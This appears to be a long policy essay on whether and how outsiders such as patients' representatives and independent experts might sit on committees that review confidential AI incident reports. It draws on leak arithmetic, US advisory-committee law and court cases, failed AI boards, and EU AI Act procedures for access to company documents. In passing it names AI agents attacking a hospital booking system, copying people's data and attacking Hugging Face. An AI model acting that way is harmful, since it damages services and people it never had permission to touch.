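This is an argument for equal treatment, which a government could provide by admitting the patients' representative or by removing the executives. Whether that leads to an outside seat depends on the other arguments. The people already inside may resist either change. Goodin observes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people who have a vote tend to oppose extending it, since each new voter dilutes their power.

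### What another reader adds to the chance of a leak

Adding outside members makes a leak more likely, because every person who reads a secret can reveal it, on purpose or by accident. Congress acted on similar reasoning in 1980, when it cut the number of its committees that hear about covert operations from eight to two.

A simple formula shows how the risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. Suppose each of *n* readers has the same probability *q* of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. The table uses a *q* of 0.5 percent, a figure invented for illustration.

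| People who have read the file | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 12 | 5.8% |
| 60 | 26.0% |
| 62 | 26.7% |
| 174 | 58% |

Adding two outsiders to a committee of ten raises the risk by about one percentage point. But committee members are rarely the only readers. If fifty engineers, lawyers and agency staff have also seen the file, adding the two outsiders increases the number of readers from 60 to 62 and raises the risk by about 0.7 points, from 26 percent. The result for 174 people is more worrying, though a group that size is closer to a whole advisory system than a single committee.

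These results depend heavily on *q*. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same expression to model how long a conspiracy can stay secret. (He later corrected the model for groups that change in size, which does not affect groups of constant size.) From three exposed scandals, including an American government study that left men with syphilis untreated, he estimated the yearly chance of exposure per person at between about 4 in a million and 2.45 in 10,000. At the highest estimate, twelve members would have a 0.3 percent chance of a leak and 174 would have about a 4 percent chance. Grimes deliberately kept his estimates low by assuming that very many people knew each secret. He was also studying the exposure of wrongdoing, which is different from an adviser carelessly mentioning an unfixed software flaw. A committee cannot take its *q* from his figures,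 but they show that 0.5 percent is far from an established value.

People also differ in how likely they are to leak. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a study of American government leaks, cites a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s in which 42 percent of the current and former senior officials who replied indicated that they had leaked to the press at least once. Only half of those contacted replied, and the survey did not ask specifically about classified information. But Pozen argues persuasively that senior officials leak because they know journalists and can gain from press coverage, while most career civil servants have little to gain and much to lose. The Hudson Institute's *Secrecy, Leaks, and Selective Prosecution* also finds that White House aides and cabinet officials leaked in all recent administrations.

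*Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the work of the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members have much to gain and little to lose by revealing it. An outside member might or might not meet this test. Whitby might badly want to warn other clinics, but she could lose her clearance and her group's seat if she did. If ten officials each have a 0.5 percent chance of leaking and two outsiders each have a 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one leak is 8.7 percent. If the outsiders' chance is only 0.1 percent each, it is 5.1 percent.

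Leaks are not independent either. A hacker who copies the committee's document store gets everything at once, whether or not the committee has two extra members. But a leaker is harder to identify among 174 people than among ten, so enlarging the group may make existing members more willing to leak. The formula leaves out both effects. It also treats every leak as equally serious, although revealing a missed warning does far less damage than revealing a method for making a pathogen deadlier.

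This argument is therefore stronger against large committees and wide access than against outsiders. A committee could keep the number of readers constant by giving an outsider a seat that would otherwise go to an official, and it could show her only the pages she needs. Outsiders would still pose one risk, because a small clinic or charity probably protects its computers less well than an intelligence agency does. The committee could reduce that risk by keeping the file on its own premises.

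### Fewer reports from companies

Companies that report incidents voluntarily can stop. A company deciding whether to report will weigh the benefit of government help against the risk of lawsuits, bad publicity and lost trade secrets. Outside members may seem to increase those risks, particularly if one of them represents people the company has harmed. The company might then report less, and the committee would know less about the dangers it was meant to oversee. The Department of Homeland Security used similar reasoning in 2006. It wanted infrastructure companies to share sensitive information freely, so it exempted a forum for them from the federal law on advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings and balanced membership.

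However, companies may fear punishment most, and outsiders usually cannot punish them. American pilots report their safety mistakes to NASA because they did not trust their regulator to receive the reports. The Super Intelligence Force already includes the head of an agency that is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan reports that its leaders have also warned companies that they will not tolerate "inadequate corrective action" or "a failure to take responsibility". A company willing to report to that body may not be much more reluctant if an outsider, such as a hospital administrator, also has a seat. Nobody seems to have measured how AI companies would respond, so a committee should treat a large drop in reporting as possible but unproven.

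The argument also weakens when reporting is compulsory. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most capable AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A company subject to such a law cannot lawfully withhold a report because it dislikes who might read it, but it can still use bland wording and omit helpful details the law does not require. With Whitby on the committee, the company's lawyers might write six pages instead of forty. The objection therefore depends mainly on how the committee gets its reports.

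### Silence and borrowed legitimacy

A committee gains credibility when it includes its critics. If its rules forbid those critics from saying what they read or how they voted, the public may assume they agreed with its decisions. The group that sent them may also stop campaigning because it believes someone is looking after its interests. An outside seat could then leave that group worse off than having no seat. Renaissance Numérique similarly complains that consultation can give decisions a "varnish of democracy".

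The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic account of co-optation in his 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor region of the American South. He defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership to avert threats to its stability or existence. He distinguished two kinds. Formal co-optation gives people a visible role and some responsibility for decisions but little power over them, as with the valley's voluntary farmers' associations. Informal co-optation gives real influence to groups that are strong enough to cause trouble. The established agricultural colleges and their allies in the farm lobby had so much influence that they changed the agency's policies.

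Selznick's account suggests that an AI committee might give a public seat to a kidney patients' group while a large cloud computing company influences its decisions through private calls. A list of members would not show the company's influence.

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation in urban programmes, published a ladder of participation in 1969. She classed the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, as nonparticipation, and the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens real power. Her example of placation was a board with a few hand-picked poor members whom the other members could easily outvote. Whitby's seat, with full access and one vote in nine, would probably count as placation. Access could make Whitby better informed without moving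 her up the ladder, because Arnstein ranked participation by power over the outcome.

Supporters of outside seats can answer that an outsider may win important changes in private, and that a committee without her would decide without hearing her. Both points may be true, but secrecy makes them hard to check because neither the clinics nor the public can tell whether Whitby improved a decision or lost every vote.

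A duty of silence can also reduce a group's influence elsewhere. Renaissance Numérique reports that civil society organisations have the most scope to influence a decision at the start, when they can campaign to put an issue on the agenda, and afterwards, when they can publish criticism. They have the least when an institution formally adopts the decision. A group that accepts a strict duty of silence may therefore gain a vote at the stage where outsiders are usually weakest but give up its best opportunities to influence the decision.

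This objection is strong if the member has no right of public dissent, but much weaker if she can announce that she disagreed, resign with a short explanation, or publish her vote without revealing the restricted facts behind it.

### Speaking for a diffuse public

A representative needs some authority from the people she represents, and they need a way to hold her to account. A popular AI model has hundreds of millions of users with no common organisation, so they cannot choose or dismiss a representative. Anyone who claims to speak for them on a committee therefore does so without their permission. Lagerspetz similarly argues that representation of future generations counts as participation only when those represented can authorise it.

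Groups that claim to serve the public also disagree about what it needs. Some give priority to catastrophes that future systems might cause, others to discrimination that present systems cause. Renaissance Numérique firmly favours the second priority and argues that wealthy technology donors have promoted the first. Funding complicates the matter on all sides, since Renaissance Numérique also found that Google, Microsoft and IBM were among the most common funders of 130 organisations working on safe or ethical AI in a Stanford University database.

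The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes broad public participation in AI governance. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argued that it duplicates existing democratic institutions and uses resources in ways that can create new injustices. People with spare time can attend meetings more easily than people with two jobs. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) cites him in proposing a middle course, in which civil society organisations and ombudsmen (public officials who handle complaints) act on behalf of affected people.

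An outside member who represents the public imperfectly may still bring a committee closer to the public's interests than an empty seat would. Leaving the seat empty is not neutral, because small groups with large interests organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake, as the economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965. A handful of AI companies can afford to lobby a committee every week, while most of their users cannot.

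The objection applies mainly to a seat for "the public". The clinics Whitby represents can meet, choose her and replace her. The virologist does not claim to represent anyone, so nobody can accuse her of representing people badly.

### Members without technical training

One objection to giving seats to people from affected groups is that many of them would add little to the committee's judgement and take places that experts could fill. A member must understand the evidence to judge whether a company has contained an agent, and many people from these groups have no training in machine learning or computer security. They may defer to the company's engineers or reject sound advice because they cannot follow it.

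In 2026, South Korea's government and National Assembly disagreed over the outside members of a committee that oversees about $4.5 billion in public money for a semiconductor project. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Fruit sandwich with a side of chips* reports that the three private members representing industry were the head of a dessert café, an orthopaedic specialist who runs a university, and a former official of the ruling party. The Assembly's budget committee complained that none of them was a semiconductor expert. The government answered that the law did not require such experts, that the members covered different areas of urban development, and that the oversight committee also included officials responsible for semiconductors.

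That answer is reasonable if the committee divides its work and actually includes the experts. In an April 2026 column, ZDNet Korea's *[기자수첩] 국가전략위 'AI 민주주의' 분과에 AI 전문가는 없다*, a reporter complained that another Korean body, a national subcommittee on "AI democracy", had specialists in politics, administration and civil society but none in AI. An official said that the subcommittee exchanged views with members of other subcommittees. The reporter replied that occasional advice was no substitute for an expert who followed the work throughout.

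Choosing people from business does not guarantee technical skill. In *Five men and an algorithm*, Burns (2026) criticised Estonia's AI advisory committee, which consisted of three entrepreneurs, a venture capitalist and an information technology figure. She wrote that none of them had deep experience of building or researching AI systems, and none represented the vulnerable communities that AI would affect. Technical knowledge and knowledge of harm are separate requirements, and by her account this committee lacked both.

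The objection is therefore about the mix of members and the help they receive. Whitby could judge whether "minor disruption" was a fair description of three days without dialysis bookings, but she could not tell from the company's code whether its repair would hold. She would need advice on the repair from someone who did not work for the company, and that adviser would also have to read the file, adding one more person who could leak it.

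## Appointing and removing outside members

Suppose a federal agency runs the committee in the clinics' case and wants two outside members on it, the virologist in a personal capacity and Carol Whitby as the clinics' representative.

### Nominations, conflicts and pay

American agencies have wide discretion in choosing their advisers. Some ask the public for names through the Federal Register, the government's official journal, while others approach people they already know. In March 2016 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have created a formal way for the public to recommend members and required agencies to ignore party affiliation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2016). The Senate did not pass it. The clinics could therefore recommend Whitby, but the agency would not have to choose her or give a reason for refusing.

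The agency would handle the two outsiders' conflicts of interest differently. The virologist would normally become a "special government employee", a temporary status for people who work for the government up to 130 days a year. She would disclose her finances confidentially, and a criminal statute would bar her from matters in which she had a financial stake, unless the appointing official decided that the government's need for her outweighed the conflict. Whitby would generally disclose nothing, because officials expect a representative to argue for her group.

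That is reasonable for the interest everyone knows about, but Whitby might have others, such as shares in a rival AI company. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that some agencies had appointed experts as representatives when they wanted the experts' independent advice, so those experts avoided the usual conflict checks. A committee that handles AI companies' secrets should probably ask representatives for the same financial disclosures as everyone else, even if it doesn't disqualify them for having an interest.

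Conflict-of-interest rules can also exclude people with useful knowledge. In 2010 President Obama told agencies to stop appointing registered lobbyists to advisory committees. He wanted to reduce the influence of special interests. But public-interest groups also employ registered lobbyists, and those lobbyists often know the policy best. In 2014 his administration limited the ban to members who serve in a personal capacity.

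Federal law permits pay for committee members up to a civil-service maximum, along with travel expenses, but doesn't guarantee them a salary. Whitby's clinics might keep paying her while she attended meetings, but a dialysis patient who earned an hourly wage would lose money. The AI company could pay him, but he would then depend on the company whose conduct he was judging. The agency could avoid both problems by paying members itself, or by charging all the companies a fee and distributing the money without letting the companies choose who received it.

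### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it feared that industry was using advisory committees to influence policy in private. A House report cited a meeting about a proposed government questionnaire on industrial waste. Business representatives attended, but nobody from a conservation, clean-water or consumer group did.

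The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups that the president or a federal agency establishes or uses to obtain advice. About 1,000 such committees exist in any given year, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a summary by ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure. The Act's current text, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. The committee's founders must also try to protect its advice from inappropriate influence by a special interest or by whoever appoints the members.

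Other rules limit what the committee can do on its own. It must file a charter before it meets. A federal official must attend every meeting and may adjourn it. The committee can only advise unless a statute or the president provides otherwise, so even if it voted unanimously against restarting a training run, an official would still make the decision. Most committees expire after two years unless renewed.

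Meetings are open to the public by default, and people may submit statements. The president or the agency head can close part of a meeting by giving written reasons that fit one of the ten grounds in the Government in the Sunshine Act. The grounds include properly classified information, trade secrets, personal privacy and certain law-enforcement records, but not embarrassment. They cover most of the reasons for keeping AI safety information confidential. A committee that closes meetings must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

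Under the Act, a committee can have outside members and still keep secrets. Whitby's committee could discuss its general policy in public, close the meeting for the forty-page report, and let her stay. The Act doesn't give her a right to stay, however, because closing a meeting to the public is a separate decision from giving a member access to classified files.

The Act does not apply to committees that the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve establishes or uses. It also exempts committees of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if the director decides that national security prevents them from complying. Committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, such as the Justice Department's task force, are exempt too. Congress can exempt other committees by statute.

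### Whether Sacks and Rice bring the Act into play

The Super Intelligence Force probably loses the exclusion for all-government committees if its two external participants, David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, count as members.

A 2005 appeals court decision suggests that they do not count. Vice President Dick Cheney had led a group of officials that developed an energy policy, and two organisations sued, arguing that energy executives had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. The court held that an outsider is a member only if he has a vote or, in a group that works by consensus, a veto. Attending meetings and influencing the result is not enough. Under that test, Sacks and Rice do not make the Act apply if they only give advice, as the charter suggests. They might if the Force works by consensus and either can block its report.

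Even then, the government would have other defences. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, is also the director of national intelligence and could try to use his office's exemption, though a court might ask whether the Force belonged to his office or to the president. The Act's regulations also exclude groups whose work is primarily operational, and the government could argue that this covers the Force because it mainly runs a reporting system and coordinates agencies. That argument is weaker because one of the Force's main products is a report to the president.

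The 2005 test gives officials a reason to deny outsiders a vote. If the Force gave a civil-liberties group a voting seat, it might have to balance its membership, announce its meetings and justify closing them. It could avoid these requirements by inviting the same group to every meeting as a non-voting adviser. Congress could remove this incentive by letting committees that handle restricted AI information admit outside voting members under narrower disclosure rules.

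The president's science council differs because its outsiders are members. The council was on President Biden's 2023 list of committees continuing under the Act. Trump has since re-established it, and its report on AI risk should be subject to the balance and open-meeting rules unless an exemption applies. The Act would probably not cover a private body such as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, even if officials often took its advice. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not apply to a bar association committee that advised the Justice Department on possible judges.

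### The balance rule in court

A group that considers a committee unbalanced can sue, but it is unlikely to win a seat that way. In the 1980s the Department of Agriculture set up a committee on bacteria and other microorganisms in food. Six of its 18 members worked for food companies, six worked for the federal government and none came from a consumer organisation. Five consumer groups and an organisation for older people sued and lost, first in a trial court and then on appeal in the D.C. Circuit, where the three judges each took a different view (*Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, 1989).

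Judge Friedman thought that courts could enforce the balance rule but that the committee satisfied it. He reasoned that the committee's work was highly technical, so it could be balanced without a consumer advocate. Judge Edwards agreed that courts could enforce the rule but found a violation, because food safety standards involve policy choices that affect consumers' health. He would have judged balance by members' jobs and backgrounds, without investigating their opinions. Judge Silberman thought that courts should not decide the question. He pointed out that everyone eats, so every American is a consumer, and calling itself a consumer group does not give an organisation a better claim to a seat. People also disagree about whether more regulation helps consumers or mostly raises prices.

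While the appeal was pending, the department appointed six more members, including Frank Calia, a medical professor whom the plaintiffs had recommended. The opinions do not establish that the lawsuit caused his appointment, but the plaintiffs had given the department an easy way to answer the complaint by recommending three qualified people.

Silberman's objection would also make it hard for AI users to sue for a seat, since they disagree about what they need. The clinics have an easier case because they can identify a specific injury.

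Industry has also used the balance rule. A federal workplace-safety institute planned to study whether diesel exhaust harmed underground miners and asked a board of scientists to review the plan. Mine owners objected that the board had no expert chosen by the affected companies or labour groups. In *Cargill, Incorporated v. United States of America* (1999), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that judges can enforce the rule but must give agencies considerable latitude. The court rejected the owners' claim of imbalance because it considered scientific review "politically neutral and technocratic", and because the owners had not shown that the board favoured one side.

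The owners also lost on conflicts of interest. They pointed out that eight of the fifteen board members at a meeting had received more than $4 million in active grants from the institute or the National Cancer Institute, which were conducting the study. Two members were negotiating for jobs with agencies whose powers might grow if the study found a danger. The judges said these negotiations troubled them but did not prove inappropriate influence, since they involved only two of the fifteen members. This ruling does not set a safe standard for an AI committee, because a member who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to please it.

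The owners won on only one point, that the institute had filed the board's charter with the wrong House committee. The Fifth Circuit told the trial court to devise a remedy, but warned that a ban on using the board's work should be a last resort.

In the third case, Attorney General William Barr appointed 18 current and former law-enforcement officials in January 2020 to a commission to study policing. None had a background in criminal defence, civil rights or community organising. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights legal organisation, sued. On October 1, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr* that the commission violated the balance rule and had failed to file a charter, announce its meetings properly or appoint the required federal official.

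The government had barely defended the membership. It relied instead on an exemption for officials from different levels of government who meet to manage shared federal programmes. Bates rejected this argument because the commission's subjects were much wider, including respect for the police and community development.

Bates did not halt the commission's work until October, and his final order in November let the government publish the commission's report if it either complied with the Act or printed a notice of the violations near the beginning. Barr published the report with the notice in December. According to Bates's later opinion, *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr* (2021), the Fund also won its claim that the commission had no safeguards against inappropriate influence, and it obtained an order for more documents. The Fund never got a seat on the commission, but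 the notice weakened the report's claim to represent balanced advice.

These decisions suggest that a committee's task matters more than the plaintiff's exposure to harm. A panel that only checks whether a company ran a bioweapons test correctly can probably satisfy the Act with scientists alone. A panel that advises whether a company may resume training after harming clinics is making a policy judgement, so an excluded group has a better argument. The Fifth Circuit has also accepted that a new assignment can put a committee out of balance. In a 1983 case, a commission of business executives was balanced for finding savings in government, but a court found it unbalanced after it moved into policy on food benefits.

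Most federal appeals courts that have considered the issue accept that judges can enforce the balance rule, although the Ninth Circuit has refused to do so for trade committees. Walters argues in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* that the rule could prevent special interests from dominating committees but generally goes unused, because courts either decline to apply it or defer heavily to agencies. A group that wants a seat will usually do better to propose a qualified person before the agency chooses its members than to sue afterwards.

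### Three AI boards that did not last

The Department of Homeland Security included civil-rights advocates when it created its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. The 22 original members included Maya Wiley, Damon Hewitt and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led organisations concerned with civil rights or digital liberties. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies were also members. The homeland security secretary chose the members and chaired the board. Company executives held more than half the seats, so they could outvote the advocates.

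The board's main public product was a November 2024 framework of voluntary responsibilities for companies that develop AI or use it in services such as power and water. No public record shows that members received confidential incident reports or the results of dangerous-capability tests. The executives knew their own companies' secrets, but serving with them did not give the advocates access. The board shows that a government can appoint critics alongside chief executives, but it provides little evidence about whether critics can handle restricted files.

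The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board lasted about nine months. On January 20, 2025, the new administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, and Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the board. The dismissals also interrupted another board's investigation of Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The department did not have to show that any member had done anything wrong. A one-year term would not have protected a member, because the department abolished the memberships themselves.

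Google's external AI council lasted even less time. On March 26, 2019, the company announced eight members it had chosen to advise it on difficult ethical questions, including technologists, philosophers, a former diplomat and Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google said they would speak as individuals, not for their institutions. More than 2,500 employees signed a petition against James because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration, and one member resigned. Google closed the council on April 4, before its first meeting, so the members never reviewed restricted information as a council.

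Google may have wanted a range of political views, but it had not agreed with its staff or the people affected by its products on which views the council needed. Asking for objections to a provisional list of members might have revealed the dispute before they accepted their seats. The company would still have had to decide whether an objection showed that a candidate was unfit or only that others disagreed with her.

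Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, created an ethics board in 2018 and in 2019 accepted its recommendation not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a confidential proposal for a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

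Unlike the members of Google's council, Axon's advisers had seen non-public product plans and had time to discuss them. They could therefore object before the company made a public commitment, but their vote did not bind it. Their resignations had a more immediate effect, probably because losing most of an ethics board damages a company publicly. However, members can resign only once, and a single representative such as Whitby would put much less pressure on a company by resigning alone.

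### Removal from a board with access to secrets

Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had much better access and, formally, greater independence. Congress created the board in 2004 after the September 11 attacks and made it an independent agency in 2007. It reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effects on privacy and civil liberties. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, for staggered six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Members see classified information about surveillance. They are federal officers, so they do not quite fit the definition of outside members, but four of the five work part-time and may keep careers outside government.

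In January 2025 the White House asked the board's three Democratic members to resign and dismissed them when they refused. Only one member remained, too few for the board to conduct much of its official business. Two of those dismissed, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, arguing that Congress had intended to protect the board's independence. In 2007 Congress had removed wording from the law that said members served at the president's pleasure. The government replied that the law still contained no explicit limit on the president's power to dismiss them.

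Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful. He reasoned that members could hardly oversee the executive branch if the president could dismiss them for doing so. An appeals court suspended his ruling that summer while it considered the government's appeal, so the two men stayed off the board. Even a successful lawsuit can therefore leave a committee without its critics for months while the programmes it oversees continue.

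An explicit rule that an official may remove a member only for misconduct or neglect would help, although a president may still claim a constitutional power to ignore it. Private bodies can make stronger promises because they can put a member's term in a contract or in their bylaws, although whoever can amend the bylaws may take the promise back. The clinics should be able to replace Whitby because she represents them, but the agency and the AI company should not be able to remove her for disagreeing.

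Vacancies also need a rule, because an official who cannot dismiss Whitby could leave her seat empty when her term ends. The clinics could have thirty days to name a successor, after which the committee could continue without one. Otherwise, the clinics could block every decision by refusing to nominate anyone.

### A member for people with no organisation

Unlike the clinics, thousands of individuals whose data an AI agent copied may not know one another, and perhaps only the company or the attacked service has a list of their names. Giving that list to the committee would expose them again, so the service could send them all a notice on the committee's behalf, inviting them to apply for a seat or object to the candidates.

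American courts use similar methods to find representatives for scattered groups. In a large bankruptcy, an official usually invites major unsecured creditors to serve on a committee that represents all unsecured creditors. In a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of many with similar claims, a judge must decide whether the named plaintiffs and their lawyers will adequately protect the whole group. Someone independent of both the company and the agency could make a similar decision for an AI committee. That person should not choose only the people with the largest financial losses, because a cancelled dialysis appointment may do great harm even if it costs little money.

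An election would give the member clearer authority, but many victims might not vote, and a well-funded advocacy group could organise enough votes to win. A lottery avoids campaigning and reaches people who would never apply, but it can easily miss a small group that suffered most. If seriously harmed people make up 5 percent of a large list, a random draw of ten includes at least one of them only about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^10). A draw of sixty raises the chance to about 95 percent.

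The committee could combine these methods. It could draw a panel of perhaps sixty people by lot, reserve some places for those who suffered serious harm, pay all the panelists for their time, and let them choose one of their own to join the committee. She would answer to the rest of the panel, who could question her about her general approach and replace her if they lost confidence in her. They would not need to read the restricted file to do this.

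That takes time, and a committee deciding whether to restart training next week could not wait for it. It could appoint a temporary member from an existing patients' or consumers' organisation and let the panel confirm or replace her later. Nobody can list the victims of the next incident in advance, so to represent them a committee could include members from services that an agent might plausibly attack, such as hospitals and water companies, and change which services hold those seats as the risks change.

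## The European Union's separation of stakeholder seats from access

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI in all 27 member countries, puts representatives and experts on separate bodies. Organisations with an interest in the rules sit on an Advisory Forum, and independent experts, who do not represent any group, sit on a Scientific Panel. Only the Panel has a procedure for reading companies' confidential documents. The virologist could therefore apply to the Panel, while Carol Whitby's clinics, if they were in Europe, would apply to the Forum.

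The European Commission, the Union's executive, appointed both bodies on June 1, 2026. They advise its AI Office and national authorities on applying the Act, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### The Advisory Forum

The Commission chose the Forum's 174 appointed members from more than 700 applicants. Five institutions also have permanent seats: the Union's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and three European standards organisations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member countries. The Forum may write opinions and recommendations when either asks. It can set up sub-groups, must meet at least twice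 a year and publishes an annual report. The Commission must consult the Forum before asking for technical standards under the Act.

Many of the Forum's members openly represent an organisation or industry. Lukáš Benzl, who chairs the Czech AI association, said he would represent its members, according to Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral also have seats, as does Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked.

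Article 67 of the Act requires the Commission to balance commercial against non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, small firms against larger ones, but it sets no proportions. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society group, counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, or 21 percent. It complained in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that promote rights and the public interest. The count is only a rough guide to the balance, because a public university may be non-commercial without being among the 36, and a trade association can register as a non-profit and still represent companies. Still, rights groups will probably need allies to win a vote.

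They also waited a long time for their seats. Applications closed on September 14, 2025 (MLex, *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum*, 2025), and the Commission took almost nine months to announce the members. In an open letter published by ECNL in April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals, including consumer groups, disability groups and a federation of public-service unions, complained that the AI Office had not told them enough about the timetable. They argued that without the Forum, the AI Office and the AI Board were settling many questions between themselves, which favoured groups with contacts in Brussels. ECNL later pointed out that the Forum had missed the debate over the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, to August 2028.

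In July ECNL was still asking whether the Forum would offer real consultation or mere "box-ticking". Much depended on its voting rules, which did not yet exist. The Forum adopted rules of procedure on November 16 and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. One co-chair represents the non-commercial members and the other the commercial members, so each group has half of the leadership, whatever its share of the seats. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had signed the April letter, and the commercial co-chair is Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company.

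The Commission announced that the new rules cover how the Forum works and makes decisions, but it did not describe any confidentiality terms. It often imposes such terms on its advisers. For example, its terms of reference for another expert group bind members to the same professional secrecy as officials. The Forum's own terms of reference, which the Commission keeps in its public register of expert groups, may contain a similar clause. Such a clause would limit what members may repeat, but it would not entitle them to see anything.

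Article 78 of the Act already requires everyone involved in applying it to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets, source code and details that could harm an investigation or public security. That wording seems broad enough to cover the Forum's members, so the Commission could hardly withhold a file from them on the ground that they have no duty to keep it secret.

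### The Scientific Panel's members

*Article 68*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires Panel members to be independent of AI providers and to "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the Panel at 60 experts, a number the Commission has reached, with no more than three from any European country. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, if that could affect their independence, and each publishes a declaration of interests.

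The regulation counts knowledge of fundamental rights, equality or a particular sector as relevant expertise. A discrimination lawyer could therefore qualify for the Panel, and Whitby might too if she knew enough about how AI systems affect hospitals. But she would serve as an individual, so the clinics could not instruct her and she could not send a colleague in her place.

Panel members may still work for organisations with strong views. Vice-chair Nicolas Moës heads The Future Society and Adam Gleave heads FAR AI, according to El Cronista's *UN*. Both organisations are non-profits. In November The Future Society helped write an open letter urging European leaders to enforce the AI rules fully, with possible steps including fines and removing models from the market, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Panel's rules allow such employment because they require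 independence from AI providers, not from campaigning organisations. The ban on instructions is harder to check when a member's employer campaigns on the Panel's own subject.

The rules also do not require independence from the Commission. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist on the Panel, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Depending on the terms of that job, he may not count as an outside member.

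### How an expert gets a company's documents

Suppose an AI company's agent has broken into a European hospital's booking system, and the AI Office asks the Panel whether the underlying model poses a wider risk. After consulting the Panel's chair, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur to lead the work, along with two contributors. It considers their expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and any security concerns. The rapporteur can ask for documents the company has not published through a procedure in Regulation 2025/454.

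She must first persuade at least a third of the Panel, or 20 of its 60 members, to authorise the request. If the three people working on the case count towards the 20, they need 17 more. The other members must decide without seeing the documents, and agreeing to the request does not entitle them to read the documents later.

The request must name the three experts and state its purpose. The rapporteur must show that she cannot do her task without the documents and that she is asking for no more than she needs in amount, scope, detail and type. This may be difficult because she does not know what the company has. If she asks only for the company's incident report, she may miss system logs that contradict it. If she asks for everything about the incident, the AI Office may decide she has asked for too much.

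The AI Office then judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks from when the request is complete, and it can ask for more information before deciding. If it refuses, it must give the Panel reasons. The regulation provides no appeal. However, the AI Office must regularly tell the AI Board about the requests it receives and its decisions, so national governments could notice if it refused too many.

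If the AI Office approves, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which asks the company for the documents under Article 91 of the Act. The company can face a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The two-week limit does not cover the company's reply time, so the rapporteur could wait much longer.

Before reading the reply, the rapporteur must declare that she will use it only for the stated purpose and describe how she will keep it confidential. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk. Otherwise it gives her and the two contributors the documents through a secure system for a limited time, which it can extend if she justifies the extension. This is a strict form of staged access, because normally only three of the Panel's 60 members see the material. If the Panel later votes on a question that depends on the documents, the other 57 have to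 rely on what those three can tell them.

| Step | Members of the 60-person Panel |
|---|---|
| Ask the chair to seek a hearing with stakeholders | At least 3 |
| Authorise a request for company documents | At least 20 |
| Issue a formal alert about a model | At least 31 |
| Read the company's documents | Normally 3 |

### Alerts, publication and dismissal

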